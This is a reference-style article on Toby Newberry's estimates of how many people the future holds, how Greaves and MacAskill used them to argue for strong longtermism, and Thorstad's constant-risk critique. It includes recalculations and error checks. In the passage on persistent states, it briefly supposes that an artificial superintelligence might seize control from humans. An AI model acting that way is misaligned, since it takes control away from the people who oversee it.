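# How Toby Newberry's estimates of future population have been used and criticised

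## What Newberry estimated and how

The expected number of future lives is an estimate of how many people will live after today, averaged over possible futures and weighted by the probability of each. Demographers do not normally calculate it, and the United Nations projects world population only as far as 2100. Some moral philosophers care about it because, if the number is large enough, a small change in humanity's chance of survival could matter more than a large benefit to people alive now. In *How many lives does the future hold?*, Newberry (2021) estimated the number at 100 trillion or more if humanity never leaves Earth. His estimate rose to about 10^30 when he allowed for space settlement and for digital people, meaning conscious beings that run on computers and matter morally.

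The Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, published the paper in May 2021 as Technical Report T2-2021. Newberry was then at the Future of Humanity Institute, another Oxford centre. He seems to have belonged to its Research Scholars Programme, judging by the title page of *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2021), which he wrote with the philosopher Toby Ord. He described the population report as a working draft that probably contained errors, and it does contain several. A month later, Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill drew on its scenarios in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), which is the main reason the figures have spread.

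### Earlier figures

Newberry wrote that there were "no serious pre-existing attempts" to estimate the expected number of future people, which is roughly right, though others had done the basic multiplication. In a passage on nuclear war reproduced by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the astronomer Carl Sagan assumed a static population over ten million more years and arrived at about 500 trillion people yet to come. Matheny (2007), in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, counted the value of all future lives among the benefits of preventing an extinction-level asteroid impact. Newberry's companion report, *How cost effective are efforts to detect near Earth Objects*, builds directly on Matheny's paper. Newberry's 2021 estimate seems to be the first attempt to combine several very different kinds of future and weight them by probability.

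Readers are most likely to confuse Newberry's figures with those of the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom estimated that at least 10^35 biological human lives, or at least 10^58 digital ones, could exist in the part of the universe that humanity can reach. For the biological figure, he assumed that a tenth of the reachable stars have a habitable planet and that each of these planets supports a billion people for a billion years. For the digital figure, he divided his estimate of the number of computations those stars could power (about 10^85) by the number needed to simulate one human mind for a hundred years (about 10^27).

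Both claims are about what physics permits. Someone who thinks humanity will almost certainly die out next century can accept them and still expect very few future lives. Newberry wanted to estimate how many lives to expect, so he needed probabilities as well as capacities.

### Expected value and the method

Suppose a village has two possible futures:

- a 90% chance that 100 more people will be born there: 0.9 × 100 = 90
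- a 10% chance that 10,000 more people will be born there: 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,000

The expected number of births is 1,090. More than nine tenths of that number comes from the unlikely future, and neither future has exactly 1,090 births. Both points also apply to the human future as a whole.

Newberry set out four scenarios for how far humanity spreads: Earth, the Solar System, the Milky Way, and the "affectable universe", the region that our actions could still influence. For each, he estimated how many centuries humanity would last and the average number of lives per century, then multiplied the two. He based the number of lives per century on carrying capacity, the largest population that a place's resources can sustain. Critics have asked whether real populations would grow to fill that capacity.

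Newberry's unit is the "human-life-equivalent", or "life" for short, which is a being, biological or digital, that counts morally as much as one human life. He assumed that this unit will still make sense billions of years from now, and treated most questions about what our descendants might be like as outside the scope of his report.

### Earth

To estimate how long humanity might last on Earth, Newberry began with the natural risk of extinction. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, asked how high that risk could be, given that *Homo sapiens* has survived for about 200,000 years. If the yearly risk is a constant μ, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). The chance of surviving 200,000 years is therefore roughly one in a million if the yearly risk is 1 in 14,000, and about one in ten if it is 1 in 87,000. So the true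 yearly risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000.

Only survivors are around to do this calculation, which may bias the result. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled several versions of this problem. In their simplest model, the bias at most doubles the bounds. It becomes severe only if a species needs a nearly fixed and very long time to develop science, which they thought implausible.

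If the risk of extinction is 1 in 87,000 a year, humanity's expected future is 87,000 years, which Newberry treated as a minimum. Other evidence supported a higher figure, since mammalian species typically last 1 to 10 million years and humanity's close relatives, the hominins, lasted about 970,000 years on average. He settled on an estimate of 1 million years, following Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020).

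For population he used the UN's projection of about 11 billion people in 2100 and held it constant. Published estimates of Earth's carrying capacity go as low as 2 billion, but almost all are above 4 billion and some reach into the thousands of billions. (Eleven billion people alive at once is the same as 11 billion lives per century only if a life lasts about a hundred years. Shorter lives would mean more of them.) A million years is 10,000 centuries, so:

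11 billion × 10,000 = 1.1 × 10^14, or about 100 trillion lives.

That is about a thousand times the number of people who have ever lived. Our World in Data later made a similar calculation with 800,000 remaining years, 11 billion people and lives of 88 years, which also gives 100 trillion. Both calculations rest on the lifespan of mammals and the same UN projection, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Newberry's table also lists 10^16 lives if humanity lasts for the typical gap between mass extinctions, and 10^13 if it lasts for the 87,000-year floor.

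### Space settlement

In the Solar System scenario, energy limits the population. The Sun puts out about two billion times as much power as reaches Earth. Newberry multiplied his 11 billion people by that factor and got around 20 quintillion (2 × 10^19) biological lives per century, mostly in artificial habitats in space.

The duration is more of a guess, because no other species has left its planet and the fossil record is little help. Newberry set a lower bound of 1 million years and an upper bound of 5 billion years, roughly the Sun's remaining life as an ordinary star. He treated every duration in between as equally likely, which gives an average of 2.5 billion years, or 25 million centuries. Multiplying this by the number of lives per century gives 5 × 10^26 lives, which he rounded to 10^27.

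Treating all durations as equally likely is a strong assumption, because it implies a 99% chance that a civilisation which settles the Solar System lasts more than 50 million years. Spreading the probability evenly over orders of magnitude instead would reduce the average only by a factor of four, to about 590 million years. The lower bound matters more, since it rules out a civilisation that settles the Solar System and then destroys itself within a few thousand years.

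The two larger scenarios follow the same pattern with less evidence. For the Milky Way, Newberry set the upper bound at about ten trillion years from now, when stars will largely have stopped forming. He took the midpoint and then halved it to 2.5 trillion years, to allow for the possibility that the vacuum of space is unstable and will one day collapse. For the affectable universe, he relied on work by Anders Sandberg and Stuart Armstrong, who argued that intergalactic travel is possible with standard physics, and on an estimate that we could influence about 20 billion galaxies.

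### Digital people

Newberry estimated how many digital people a place could support by assuming that 1% of the available sunlight would go to them and that each would need about 20 watts, the power a human brain uses. For the Solar System, 1% of the Sun's output is around 10^24 watts, and dividing by 20 gives some 10^23 digital people, thousands of times the figure for biological people. His published figure for Earth is 140 trillion.

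Newberry's case that digital people might exist at all is weaker than his case about energy. He relies mainly on two surveys, from 2014 and 2016, in which most machine learning experts expected computers to match human workers eventually. He conceded that a machine with human abilities need not be a person in the moral sense, and concluded only that the prospect of digital people deserves a more than negligible probability. The surveys are not evidence about whether such machines would be conscious. On that question, he essentially argues that there is no compelling reason to think it impossible.

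Newberry rounded the estimates in his table to powers of ten:

| Scenario | Duration (centuries) | Lives per century | Total lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth, biological | 10^4 | 10^10 | 10^14 |
| Earth, digital | 10^4 | 10^14 | 10^18 |
| Solar System, biological | 10^8 | 10^19 | 10^27 |
| Solar System, digital | 10^7 | 10^23 | 10^30 |
| Milky Way, biological | 10^11 | 10^25 | 10^36 |
| Milky Way, digital | 10^11 | 10^34 | 10^45 |
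| Affectable universe, biological | 10^10 | 10^35 | 10^45 |
| Affectable universe, digital | 10^10 | 10^44 | 10^54 |

Newberry combined the scenarios in an online Monte Carlo model, a program that draws the uncertain inputs at random many times and averages the results. Readers supply their own credences in the four scenarios, which should sum to 1. They also choose the fraction f of future resources that goes to digital people, and the number e of digital lives that the resources for one biological life can support. A scenario with B biological lives and credence p adds p × B × (1 − f + f × e) to the total.

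### Why the largest scenario dominates

In the table, each move to a wider region of space multiplies the number of lives by a billion or more, whether those lives are biological or digital. A person's credences would have to fall just as steeply to keep the wider regions from dominating the expected total, and few people's do. If someone is 99.9% sure that humanity will stay on Earth and gives the remaining 0.1% to the biological Solar System scenario, Earth contributes about 10^14 lives to their expected total and the Solar System about 10^24. The scenario they think almost certain therefore makes up one part in ten billion of the total.

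The same arithmetic explains why a high risk of early extinction barely lowers the total. The estimates that Newberry collected run from a 1% chance of extinction by 2100, on the forecasting site Metaculus, to Ord's figure of about 50% for existential catastrophe over the long term. A 50% risk halves the expected number, and even a 99% risk divides it by only a hundred, from 10^30 to 10^28. Newberry made a related point that, for Earth alone, extinction can remove at most the million years he had assumed, while managing the risks successfully could add hundreds of millions. This reasoning applies to a danger that humanity faces only once, because a risk that recurs every century compounds and can shorten the expected duration.

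### The Doomsday Argument

The physicist Brandon Carter's Doomsday Argument is another challenge to the whole calculation. If everyone who will ever live were ranked in order of birth, a person picked at random would have a 90% chance of being in the last 90%. About 100 billion people have been born so far, so if we are typical, there is a 90% chance that fewer than a trillion people will ever live.

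Newberry had three replies. First, the argument is contested, and one rival principle, the Self-Indication Assumption, cancels it exactly by holding that you were more likely to exist if more people ever live. Second, the argument itself implies an infinite expected population, because it puts the chance that the total exceeds k times the number born so far at 1/k, and a distribution with a tail that thick has no finite average. Third, the argument gives at most a starting probability, which other evidence can change.

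The first reply matters most. Suppose someone thinks a future of 10^14 lives and one of 10^30 are equally likely. If they accept the Doomsday Argument, they divide the odds of each future by its size, because a person is less likely to have any particular place in the birth order when more people will be born. The larger future then has a probability of about 10^-16, and the expected total falls from 5 × 10^29 to about 2 × 10^14. With a finite list of scenarios like Newberry's, someone who accepts the argument therefore gets neither an infinite average nor an astronomical one. Keeping the large numbers requires rejecting the argument, as many philosophers do.

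### Checking the arithmetic

The recalculations here are this reference's own. Some of the slips are small. Newberry put the biological Milky Way scenario at about 10^35 lives in the text but 10^36 in the table, apparently because he rounded 25 billion centuries up to 10^11 for the table. For the affectable universe, he wrote that the duration was the same as for the Milky Way but used 50 trillion years instead of 2.5 trillion, so the total is 10^46 in the text and 10^45 in the table. His figure of 140 trillion digital people on Earth comes from a footnote (1% of 170,000 terawatts, divided by 12 watts) rather than from the 1,730 terawatts and 20 watts in the main text.

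Newberry made a larger error in the Milky Way's carrying capacity. His rule was to multiply the Solar System's capacity by the number of stars. With 2 × 10^19 lives and 10^11 stars, that gives 2 × 10^30 lives per century, but he printed 10^25. The error makes his biological figures for the Milky Way and everything beyond it too low by a factor of about 200,000. It may also have distorted the efficiency he used in his worked example, 10^9. That figure matches the table's ratio of digital to biological people in the Milky Way, but the ratio is only about 10^4 on Earth and in the Solar System. Correcting the capacity brings the Milky Way's ratio down to roughly 10^4 as well.

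The most serious problem is the example of "an extremely conservative reader", who has a credence of 10^-4 in settling the Solar System and none in going further, and who expects a trillionth of future resources to support digital people. Newberry reported an answer of 10^28 lives. The stated assumptions give only 10^23, which is 10^-4 × 10^27. The digital part adds just a tenth of a percent, because 10^-12 × 10^9 is 10^-3. The printed answer is therefore too high by a factor of 100,000. Even a reader who was certain of settling the Solar System would get only 10^27 from these inputs. The cause may be a misprint, since a digital fraction of 10^-4 instead of 10^-12 would give 10^28. Or the model may have drawn from wide ranges whose averages lie far above the single values in the table. On either figure, this reader would still expect a vast future population.

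The headline figure of 10^30 is harder to check, because Newberry did not publish the credences behind it. A one-in-a-million credence in the biological Milky Way scenario would give 10^30 on its own, and so would near-certainty about a Solar System full of digital people. But anyone with a credence above 10^-24 in the bottom row of the table, a digital civilisation across the affectable universe, gets more than 10^30 from that row alone, and Newberry thought it "unduly sceptical" to regard intergalactic travel as close to impossible. Credences of 1% in intergalactic settlement and 1% in its being digital would give 10^50. So 10^30 is not the figure that follows from his table and arguments, and anyone who quotes it as his best estimate is relying on credences he never stated. The Earth-only figure of 100 trillion is easier to check, because both of its inputs are published and they multiply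 correctly.

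## How the figures were used to argue for strong longtermism

In June 2021 the Oxford philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill used six of Newberry's eight scenarios in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*. Strong longtermism is the view that what matters most about anything we do now is its effect on the far future, which Greaves and MacAskill defined as everything more than about a hundred years away.

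"The Case for Strong Longtermism", by Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, argues that the expected number of future lives is vast and that some things people can do now will predictably change how the far future goes. It concludes that, if both claims are true, the best spending for the far future does many times more good than the best spending for the next hundred years. The argument allows that near-term benefits may also be large.

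The argument assumes that a life a million years from now counts as much as a life today. Greaves and MacAskill conceded that the argument would fail if we discounted future welfare at even a modest yearly rate. With a discount of 1% a year and a constant population, everything after the first century makes up only about 37% of the total value, even if humanity lasts forever, so the size of the future hardly matters. But they said that almost all moral philosophers and many economists reject such a discount.

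### The bednet benchmark

To compare the two kinds of spending, Greaves and MacAskill needed a figure for the best near-term giving. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2020 that insecticide-treated bednets save a life from malaria for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. Greaves and MacAskill treated this as a rough upper limit on the good that near-term spending can do. They acknowledged that a more speculative project might do better, and they set aside work on farm animals because including it would require comparing species.

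They assumed that bednets would keep saving lives at the same rate however much people spent on them, which favours bednets, but they left out any effects of bednets after the first century, which does not. They accepted that distributing bednets could turn out to be the best way to improve the far future, though they thought this unlikely.

### Effects that last

Most of what we do has no predictable effect a thousand years later. Greaves and MacAskill called the general form of this worry the "washing-out hypothesis", and agreed that it holds for many decisions. They argued that it fails when the world could soon settle into one of several "persistent states", conditions that tend to last a very long time once they begin. In a companion essay, *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021) compared this to a golf ball on a windy green, which rolls about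 until it drops into a hole and stays there.

Extinction is the clearest persistent state, since humanity is very unlikely to evolve again. Reducing the near-term risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth a million lives if there are 10^14 lives to come, and ten quadrillion if there are 10^24.

Greaves and MacAskill's other example was artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every domain. Such a system might seize control from humans, or a dictator might use one to make a regime permanent. In either case the future population could still be enormous, so the loss would come from those lives being worse. Some people who see no loss in happy people never being born can therefore accept this example.

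### From six scenarios to three estimates

Greaves and MacAskill's *The Case for Strong Longtermism* reproduces the rows of Newberry's table for Earth, the Solar System and the Milky Way, each with and without digital people. It omits his two rows for the affectable universe, though Greaves and MacAskill remarked that settling other galaxies would make the numbers far larger. The omission does not affect their conclusions, because they used the table to support a minimum rather than to calculate a weighted average. They wrote that any reasonable estimate of the expected number of future lives is at least 10^24. They called 10^24 their main estimate, but said they believed the right figure was substantially higher.

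To stay below 10^24 while accepting the totals in the table, a person would need all of these credences:

- less than 1 in 1,000 that humans settle the Solar System as biological beings
- less than 1 in a million that digital people fill the Solar System
- less than 1 in a trillion that biological humans fill the Milky Way
- less than 1 in 10^21 that digital people fill the Milky Way

Few people could defend being so sure about all four. Greaves and MacAskill illustrated this by asking whether you would be as surprised to learn that our descendants had spread across many solar systems as you would be to win the lottery. But someone can also reject the totals, by doubting that civilisations last so long or that populations grow to fill the available space, and so arrive at a number far below 10^24 without taking an extreme view of how likely space travel is.

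Greaves and MacAskill worried that if they used only their main estimate, their case would depend on "tiny credences in highly speculative scenarios". They therefore added a low estimate of 10^18, which corresponds to a one-in-a-billion credence in the biological Solar System scenario and no credence in digital people or settlement beyond the Solar System. Their restricted estimate, 10^14, is Newberry's figure for biological humans on Earth and assumes no chance of a larger population.

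Greaves and MacAskill also repeated Newberry's error in the Milky Way's carrying capacity. They wrote that a 0.01% credence in biological humans filling the galaxy adds at least 10^32 expected lives. With the capacity that Newberry's method gives, it would add about 10^37, so the error understates their case. It does not affect the three estimates.

The argument is older than Newberry's report. The 2019 draft of *The Case for Strong Longtermism* used a figure of 10^15 future people, based on a 1% chance that civilisation lasts another billion years with ten billion people per century. It also already gave 10^24 as the population that would result if 0.01% of the galaxy's solar systems each held as many people as Earth for a billion years. The later version could cite the published scenarios in Newberry's table, and its working figure was a billion times higher than the draft's.

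The restricted estimate does not depend on Newberry's report either. Greaves and colleagues reached 10^14 in their essay by assuming that humanity has a 0.1% chance of surviving for a billion years, and did not cite him for it. Thornley's *Summary*, a short account of the 2021 paper for the Global Priorities Institute, used the same calculation instead of the table.

### What $100 buys

Greaves and MacAskill multiplied each estimate by the reduction in risk that they thought $100 would buy. The results below are in lives saved, or benefits of equal value, and the comparable figure for bednets is 0.025. The last column, calculated for this reference, gives the expected number of future lives at which each kind of spending would do as much good as bednets.

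| Spending | Main estimate (10^24) | Low estimate (10^18) | Restricted estimate (10^14) | Future lives needed to match bednets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Further asteroid detection | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 | about 10^17 |
| Pandemic preparedness | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 | 1.4 × 10^14 |
| AI risk | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 | 2.5 × 10^10 |

All three beat bednets on the main and low estimates. On the restricted estimate, only AI does.

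The asteroid figures come from Newberry's other 2021 report, on the cost of detecting near-Earth objects. The chance that an undiscovered asteroid more than 10 kilometres wide hits Earth in the next century is about 1 in 150 million. Newberry assumed that such an impact would have a 1% chance of causing extinction, and that advance warning would cut that chance by a twentieth. Multiplying the three numbers gives a reduction in extinction risk of 1 in 300 billion, at a cost of at most $1.2 billion.

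The return on further detection is low partly because astronomers have already found most of the large asteroids. NASA's Spaceguard Survey, which began in 1996 and had cost $71 million by 2012, searched over 99% of the sky for objects of this size. Greaves and MacAskill calculate that each $100 spent on the survey was worth 0.05 lives even on the restricted estimate, twice as many as $100 spent on bednets. Further detection is nearly two thousand times less cost-effective than the survey was.

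The estimated cost of saving a life through asteroid deflection depends heavily on the assumptions used. In their companion essay, Greaves and colleagues used Matheny's older figures, in which a $20 billion deflection system halves a one-in-a-million risk. With 10^14 future lives, that works out at $400 per life saved. Newberry's assumptions, with the same number of future lives, give about $3.6 million. Two publications from 2021 with two authors in common therefore differ by a factor of 9,000 on asteroids, even with the same future population.

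For pandemics, Greaves and MacAskill used a 2017 paper by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who estimated the risk of an extinction-level pandemic this century by three methods, with results ranging from 1 in 600,000 to 1 in 50. Greaves and MacAskill dropped the method with the highest estimate, which its own authors considered flawed, and took the geometric mean of the other two, about 1 in 22,000. They then assumed that spending $250 billion on health systems would cut this risk by 1%, an absolute reduction of about 1 in 2.2 million.

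They regarded this as cautious because $250 billion is at the top of the expected cost range and the money would go to healthcare in general, not specifically to the deadliest threats. On the restricted estimate, pandemic spending is slightly less cost-effective than bednets. A slightly larger future population or a slightly cheaper programme would reverse the result.

### The AI estimate

Greaves and MacAskill assumed at least a 0.1% chance that AI causes a catastrophe as bad as extinction, or worse, in the coming century. They also assumed that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would prevent at least 1% of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen. The calculation is then:

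- 0.1% × 1% = 0.001%, so $1 billion reduces the risk by 1 in 100,000.
- $1 billion is ten million times $100, so each $100 reduces the risk by 1 in a trillion.
- A trillionth of 10^14 future lives is 100 lives.

Two surveys provide some evidence for the 0.1%, which is lower than the median answer in both. Greaves and MacAskill cited one, published in 2018, in which 352 AI researchers gave a median probability of 5% to an existential catastrophe from human-level AI. According to the online *End Notes* to MacAskill's later book *What We Owe The Future*, the survey was sent to 1,634 researchers, so only about a fifth replied. Participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks also gave a median of 5%, though people who attend such a conference are probably more worried than most.

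There is much less evidence for the 1% figure. Greaves and MacAskill offered it as their own estimate and acknowledged that there is "no hard quantitative evidence" on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work. They pointed out that the field was small, with Open Philanthropy, the only major foundation focused on it, spending less than $30 million a year. At that rate, $1 billion would have paid for more than thirty years of its grants. No one had tried spending on that scale, so the estimate of its effect was largely a guess.

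The survey and the spending figure describe AI as it was in 2020 or earlier. Anyone deciding where to give now would need new estimates of the risk and of what another $1 billion would achieve, since the cheapest useful work may already have funding. Greaves and MacAskill called neglect "crucial" to their argument. They were not sure that strong longtermism would still be true if the world already spent 10% of its income on the best long-term projects.

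### How much the AI case needs a vast future

Under the paper's assumptions, spending on AI safety saves as many expected lives per dollar as bednets if only 25 billion people are still to come. That is 200 years of births at the 125 million a year that the UN projects for 2100. If the catastrophe would kill everyone alive today, those eight billion people would supply nearly a third of the 25 billion. This version of the argument therefore doesn't depend on space settlement, digital people or even Newberry's million years on Earth.

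The argument does depend on the assumed effect of the money. On the restricted estimate, AI spending still beats bednets unless it is more than 4,000 times less effective than Greaves and MacAskill supposed. They gave an example in which the risk of catastrophe is 0.001% and $1 billion removes 0.001% of that risk. With 10^14 future lives, $100 would then save 0.001 lives, far fewer than if it were spent on bednets. They considered that combination of assumptions unreasonable, but accepted that the issue was contentious.

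A very large future population can make up for very low effectiveness. Under the same pessimistic assumptions, but with 10^24 future lives, spending $100 on AI safety would have an expected benefit of ten million lives. Newberry's larger figures therefore matter to people who think AI safety work almost never succeeds, if they are willing to act on a tiny chance of success. But if the work is as likely to increase the risk as to reduce it, its expected benefit is zero however large the future population is. Greaves and MacAskill thought it too pessimistic to insist that success is no more likely than backfiring.

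The case for asteroid detection has the best evidence about risks and costs, but it needs about a thousand times more future lives than Newberry expected on Earth. The case for AI spending needs very few future lives, but the evidence that the spending works is the weakest of the three. Greaves and MacAskill listed the cost-effectiveness figures, our ignorance of long-run effects and the reliance on small probabilities as the weakest points in their argument, but did not include the size of the future.

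Greaves and MacAskill relied more heavily on the larger estimates in their claim about duty. They argued that we ought to choose one of the best options when the stakes are very high, the personal sacrifice is fairly small and doing so breaks no serious moral rule. To show that the stakes are high enough, they appealed to "at least" the main and low estimates, both of which depend on some chance that humanity leaves Earth.

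### *What We Owe the Future*

MacAskill used Newberry's population figures in 2021, but his popular book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) does not appear to. A note to Chapter 5 cites "Newberry 2021" without a title. Newberry published two reports that year, and the book's bibliography lists only the one on asteroids. The note also comes directly after several about asteroid risk. A separate bibliography at the end of the online notes does not list Newberry.

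MacAskill's figures for the size of the future start from similar facts. The notes to Chapter 1 of *What We Owe The Future* cite fossil studies and Ord's *The Precipice* for the lifespan of mammal species. MacAskill estimates there that humans could live on Earth for perhaps 500 million years, a figure he chose to be cautious because some estimates exceed a billion. He also calculated that Earth would hold about 70 billion people if all its land outside Antarctica were as densely populated as the Netherlands.

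In the introduction he assumed a much smaller future, with a population a tenth of today's for a million years. That future would contain 775 trillion years of life, compared with 3.7 trillion lived so far, so the past would have about 0.5% as many years of life as the future. (The note accidentally gives this ratio the other way round.) If each life lasts a century, this future would contain about 8 trillion lives, less than a tenth of Newberry's figure for Earth.

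The book also defends a weaker claim than the 2021 paper. It argues for longtermism, the view that we should be particularly concerned with making the far future go well, rather than strong longtermism. MacAskill wrote in the notes that he was not defending the view that our duty to future people overrides every other reason for action, and he left the comparison with strong longtermism to an appendix. A reader can accept the book's claim without accepting an estimate of 10^24 future lives or any other particular total.

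### "The Last Human"

Newberry also advised on "The Last Human", a 2022 video by the animation channel Kurzgesagt. In its published list of sources, Kurzgesagt thanked him along with Anders Sandberg and the philosopher Korbinian Rüger. It also said that it had done its own calculations:

- **A million years on Earth:** 800,000 remaining years × 125 million births a year = 100 trillion people.
- **As long as the most successful mammals:** 9.75 million years × 125 million births a year = about 1.2 quadrillion people.
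- **Across the galaxy:** 100 billion stars × 10 billion years × 100 million births a year around each star = 10^29 people.

The first answer matches Newberry's because it uses the same UN projection and a similar lifespan for the species. The galactic figure is ten million times smaller than the 10^36 in his table. Kurzgesagt gave each star roughly the population of one Earth, while Newberry assumed that people would use most of a star's energy and that the civilisation would last much longer.

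The video's largest number, 10^42 lives in one galaxy, comes from a different method. Kurzgesagt took an estimate of how much living matter the galaxy could support and divided it on the assumption that each person would need 10,000 kilograms for a hundred years. It had reasoned that people need about 10,000 times their own weight in supporting life, but that equals 10,000 kilograms only for a person who weighs one kilogram. A more realistic weight of 70 kilograms would reduce the answer to about 10^40.

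None of these are expected numbers, because Kurzgesagt did not weight them by probability.

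## The objection that the expected number is far smaller

Newberry's figures are based on the assumptions that humanity will last a very long time and that its population will fill the space available. The philosopher David Thorstad (2023) disputed both assumptions in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. He accepted for the sake of argument that more good lives make the world better and that we should judge actions by their expected consequences, but argued that the expected number of future lives on Earth could be in the tens of billions instead of 100 trillion.

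Thorstad wrote the paper at the Global Priorities Institute, which had published Newberry's report two years earlier. He cited Newberry as a source for Greaves and MacAskill's figures, and recalculated three of the scenarios. His paper *High risk, low reward*, in *Philosophy and Public Affairs*, covers the underlying model in more detail, but it is about the value of reducing existential risk in general and does not cite Newberry. In an earlier version of the argument, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), Thorstad credited the model to Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski.

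### The constant-risk model

Suppose that each century of human existence contains v lives, that the risk of extinction is r in every century, and that a century's lives count only if humanity survives to the end of it. Once humanity has survived this century, its chance of surviving the next is 1 − r, its chance of surviving the next two is (1 − r)², and so on. The expected number of later lives is:

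v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. He does not expect it to stay that high, but if it did, with 10 billion lives per century, the result would be:

10^10 × (5/6) ÷ (1/6) = 5 × 10^10, or 50 billion lives.

A constant risk of one in six per century allows an average of five more centuries, or 50 billion lives at 10 billion per century. Newberry's figure for Earth is 2,000 times larger. Nearly all of the difference comes from duration, because he assumed almost the same population per century but expected 10,000 more centuries. The worked examples with 10 billion lives per century are this reference's own arithmetic.

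This formula gives 10^14 lives if the risk is about 1 in 10,000 per century, which is Ord's estimate of the risk from natural causes alone, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. Newberry's Earth figure is therefore roughly what we should expect if humanity poses no danger to itself, or if its efforts to reduce risk offset the dangers it creates. The Solar System scenario requires a much lower risk, 1 in 25 million per century for the duration in Newberry's text or 1 in 100 million for the longer duration in his table.

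### Why reducing the risk is worth one century at most

Suppose we could remove all of this century's risk. Otherwise, there is a probability r that humanity dies out this century, losing v lives this century and an expected v(1 − r)/r later ones, for a total of v/r. Removing the risk therefore gains an expected r × v/r = v lives, or one century's worth.

Halving the risk is worth half a century of lives, whether the risk is 20%, 2% or any other figure. A higher risk makes it more likely that our action saves humanity, but it also shortens the future we would be saving, and the two effects cancel exactly.

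Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* tests whether more generous assumptions would raise this limit. If the value of each century grows in proportion to the number of centuries elapsed, cutting a 20% risk this century by a tenth is worth half of the present century. If value grows with the square of the number of centuries, the cut is worth 4.5 centuries, and if it grows with the cube, about 60. If value does not grow, cutting the risk by a tenth in every century, which no known project could do, is worth only five-ninths of a century. Growth makes a big difference only when the risk is low. With squared growth and a risk of 0.02%, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about five million times the value of the present century.

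### What happens to the spending comparisons

In Greaves and MacAskill's AI calculation, $100 reduces the risk of catastrophe by one in a trillion. With 50 billion future lives, that saves 0.05 lives, about twice the bednet benchmark of 0.025. (The 0.05 figure is also this reference's own arithmetic; neither Thorstad nor Greaves and MacAskill give it.) On Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate, the same $100 saves 100 lives. With 50 billion future lives, further asteroid detection and pandemic preparedness, which need a much larger future population than AI spending does to match bednets, fall far behind bednets.

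The AI result is probably too low, because it combines a pessimistic estimate of total risk with Greaves and MacAskill's cautious 0.1% for AI. Someone who puts the total at one in six probably attributes much of it to AI. If AI accounts for half, and $1 billion prevents 1% of AI catastrophes, as Greaves and MacAskill guess, the money removes 0.5% of this century's risk. That is worth 50 million lives, or 5 lives per $100, which is 200 times the benchmark. AI spending can do much better than bednets even if the future is short, provided that the 1% guess is roughly right.

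Thorstad recalculated the cost of saving a year of life through pandemic spending, using the same study by Millett and Snyder-Beattie that Greaves and MacAskill relied on. He assumed a total risk of 20% per century and a programme that reduces pandemic risk only in this century. With the two risk estimates that Greaves and MacAskill kept, the cost rose from between $18 and $1,600 to between $35,000 and $3.1 million. He put the cost through global health charities at about $100. If the total risk is 1% per century, the cost through pandemic spending is still at least $1,800.

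### Risk and duration are linked

Thorstad also pointed out in a footnote that risk and the length of the future are strongly linked, so it is a mistake to estimate them separately and then multiply. This limits how people can use a figure like Newberry's, even if the figure is correct.

Suppose someone thinks that the risk is equally likely to be one in six in every century or one in a million in every century. With 10 billion lives per century, the expected number of future lives is about 5 × 10^15, almost all of it from the safer possibility. But removing this century's risk adds only 10^10 expected lives, because the expected gain is one century of life in either case. Multiplying the average risk (about 8%) by the average future gives 4 × 10^14 lives, which is 40,000 times too high.

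Greaves and MacAskill multiplied a reduction in risk by an expected number of lives. That works if the size of the reduction is unrelated to how long the future will be, but not if spending on risk reduction removes a share of the existing risk and dangerous centuries tend to be followed by other dangerous ones. So risk reduction is extremely valuable only if the expected future is large and there is a reasonable chance that the risk is high now and will be low later.

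### Recalculating Newberry's scenarios

Thorstad applied constant risks to the three biological scenarios that Greaves and MacAskill had taken from Newberry. He left out digital people because he thought their possibility, likelihood and value were open questions.

| Scenario | Newberry's total | 20% risk per century | 1% risk | 0.1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10^14 | 4 × 10^10 | 10^12 | 10^13 |
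| Solar System | 10^27 | 4 × 10^19 | 10^21 | 10^22 |
| Milky Way | 10^36 | 4 × 10^25 | 10^27 | 10^28 |

The totals for space are still enormous. Even with a 20% risk per century, the Solar System figure is larger than Greaves and MacAskill's low estimate of 10^18, because Thorstad assumed that humanity fills each region from the first century onwards. He acknowledged that this assumption was generous to the view he was criticising.

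Newberry allowed that settlement might take hundreds of thousands of years. If it takes 100,000 years and the risk is 20% per century, the chance of surviving that long is about 10^-97, and the space scenarios contribute almost nothing. If the risk is 1% per century, the chance is about 1 in 23,000, and the expected number of lives in the Solar System is still about 4 × 10^16. The space scenarios therefore depend heavily on how soon settlement happens as well as on the level of risk.

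Thorstad tested the effect of slower space settlement in a model by the philosopher Christian Tarsney. Tarsney's model assumes that humanity starts to settle other stars within a thousand years and spreads at a tenth of the speed of light. Tarsney found that a stylised $1 million project to prevent extinction does more good than the same money spent on global health if the extinction risk is below about 1.3% per century. Thorstad assumed instead that settlers spend a thousand years developing each planet before moving on to a star five light-years away. Under that assumption, the project does more good only if the risk is below about 0.15% per century.

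### The time of perils

The usual answer to the constant-risk model is the time of perils hypothesis, which holds that existential risk is high now, because we have acquired dangerous technologies before learning to control them, but will fall to a very low level and stay there. The phrase "time of perils" comes from Carl Sagan. The philosopher Derek Parfit held a similar view. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) quotes him on humanity's "most dangerous and decisive period".

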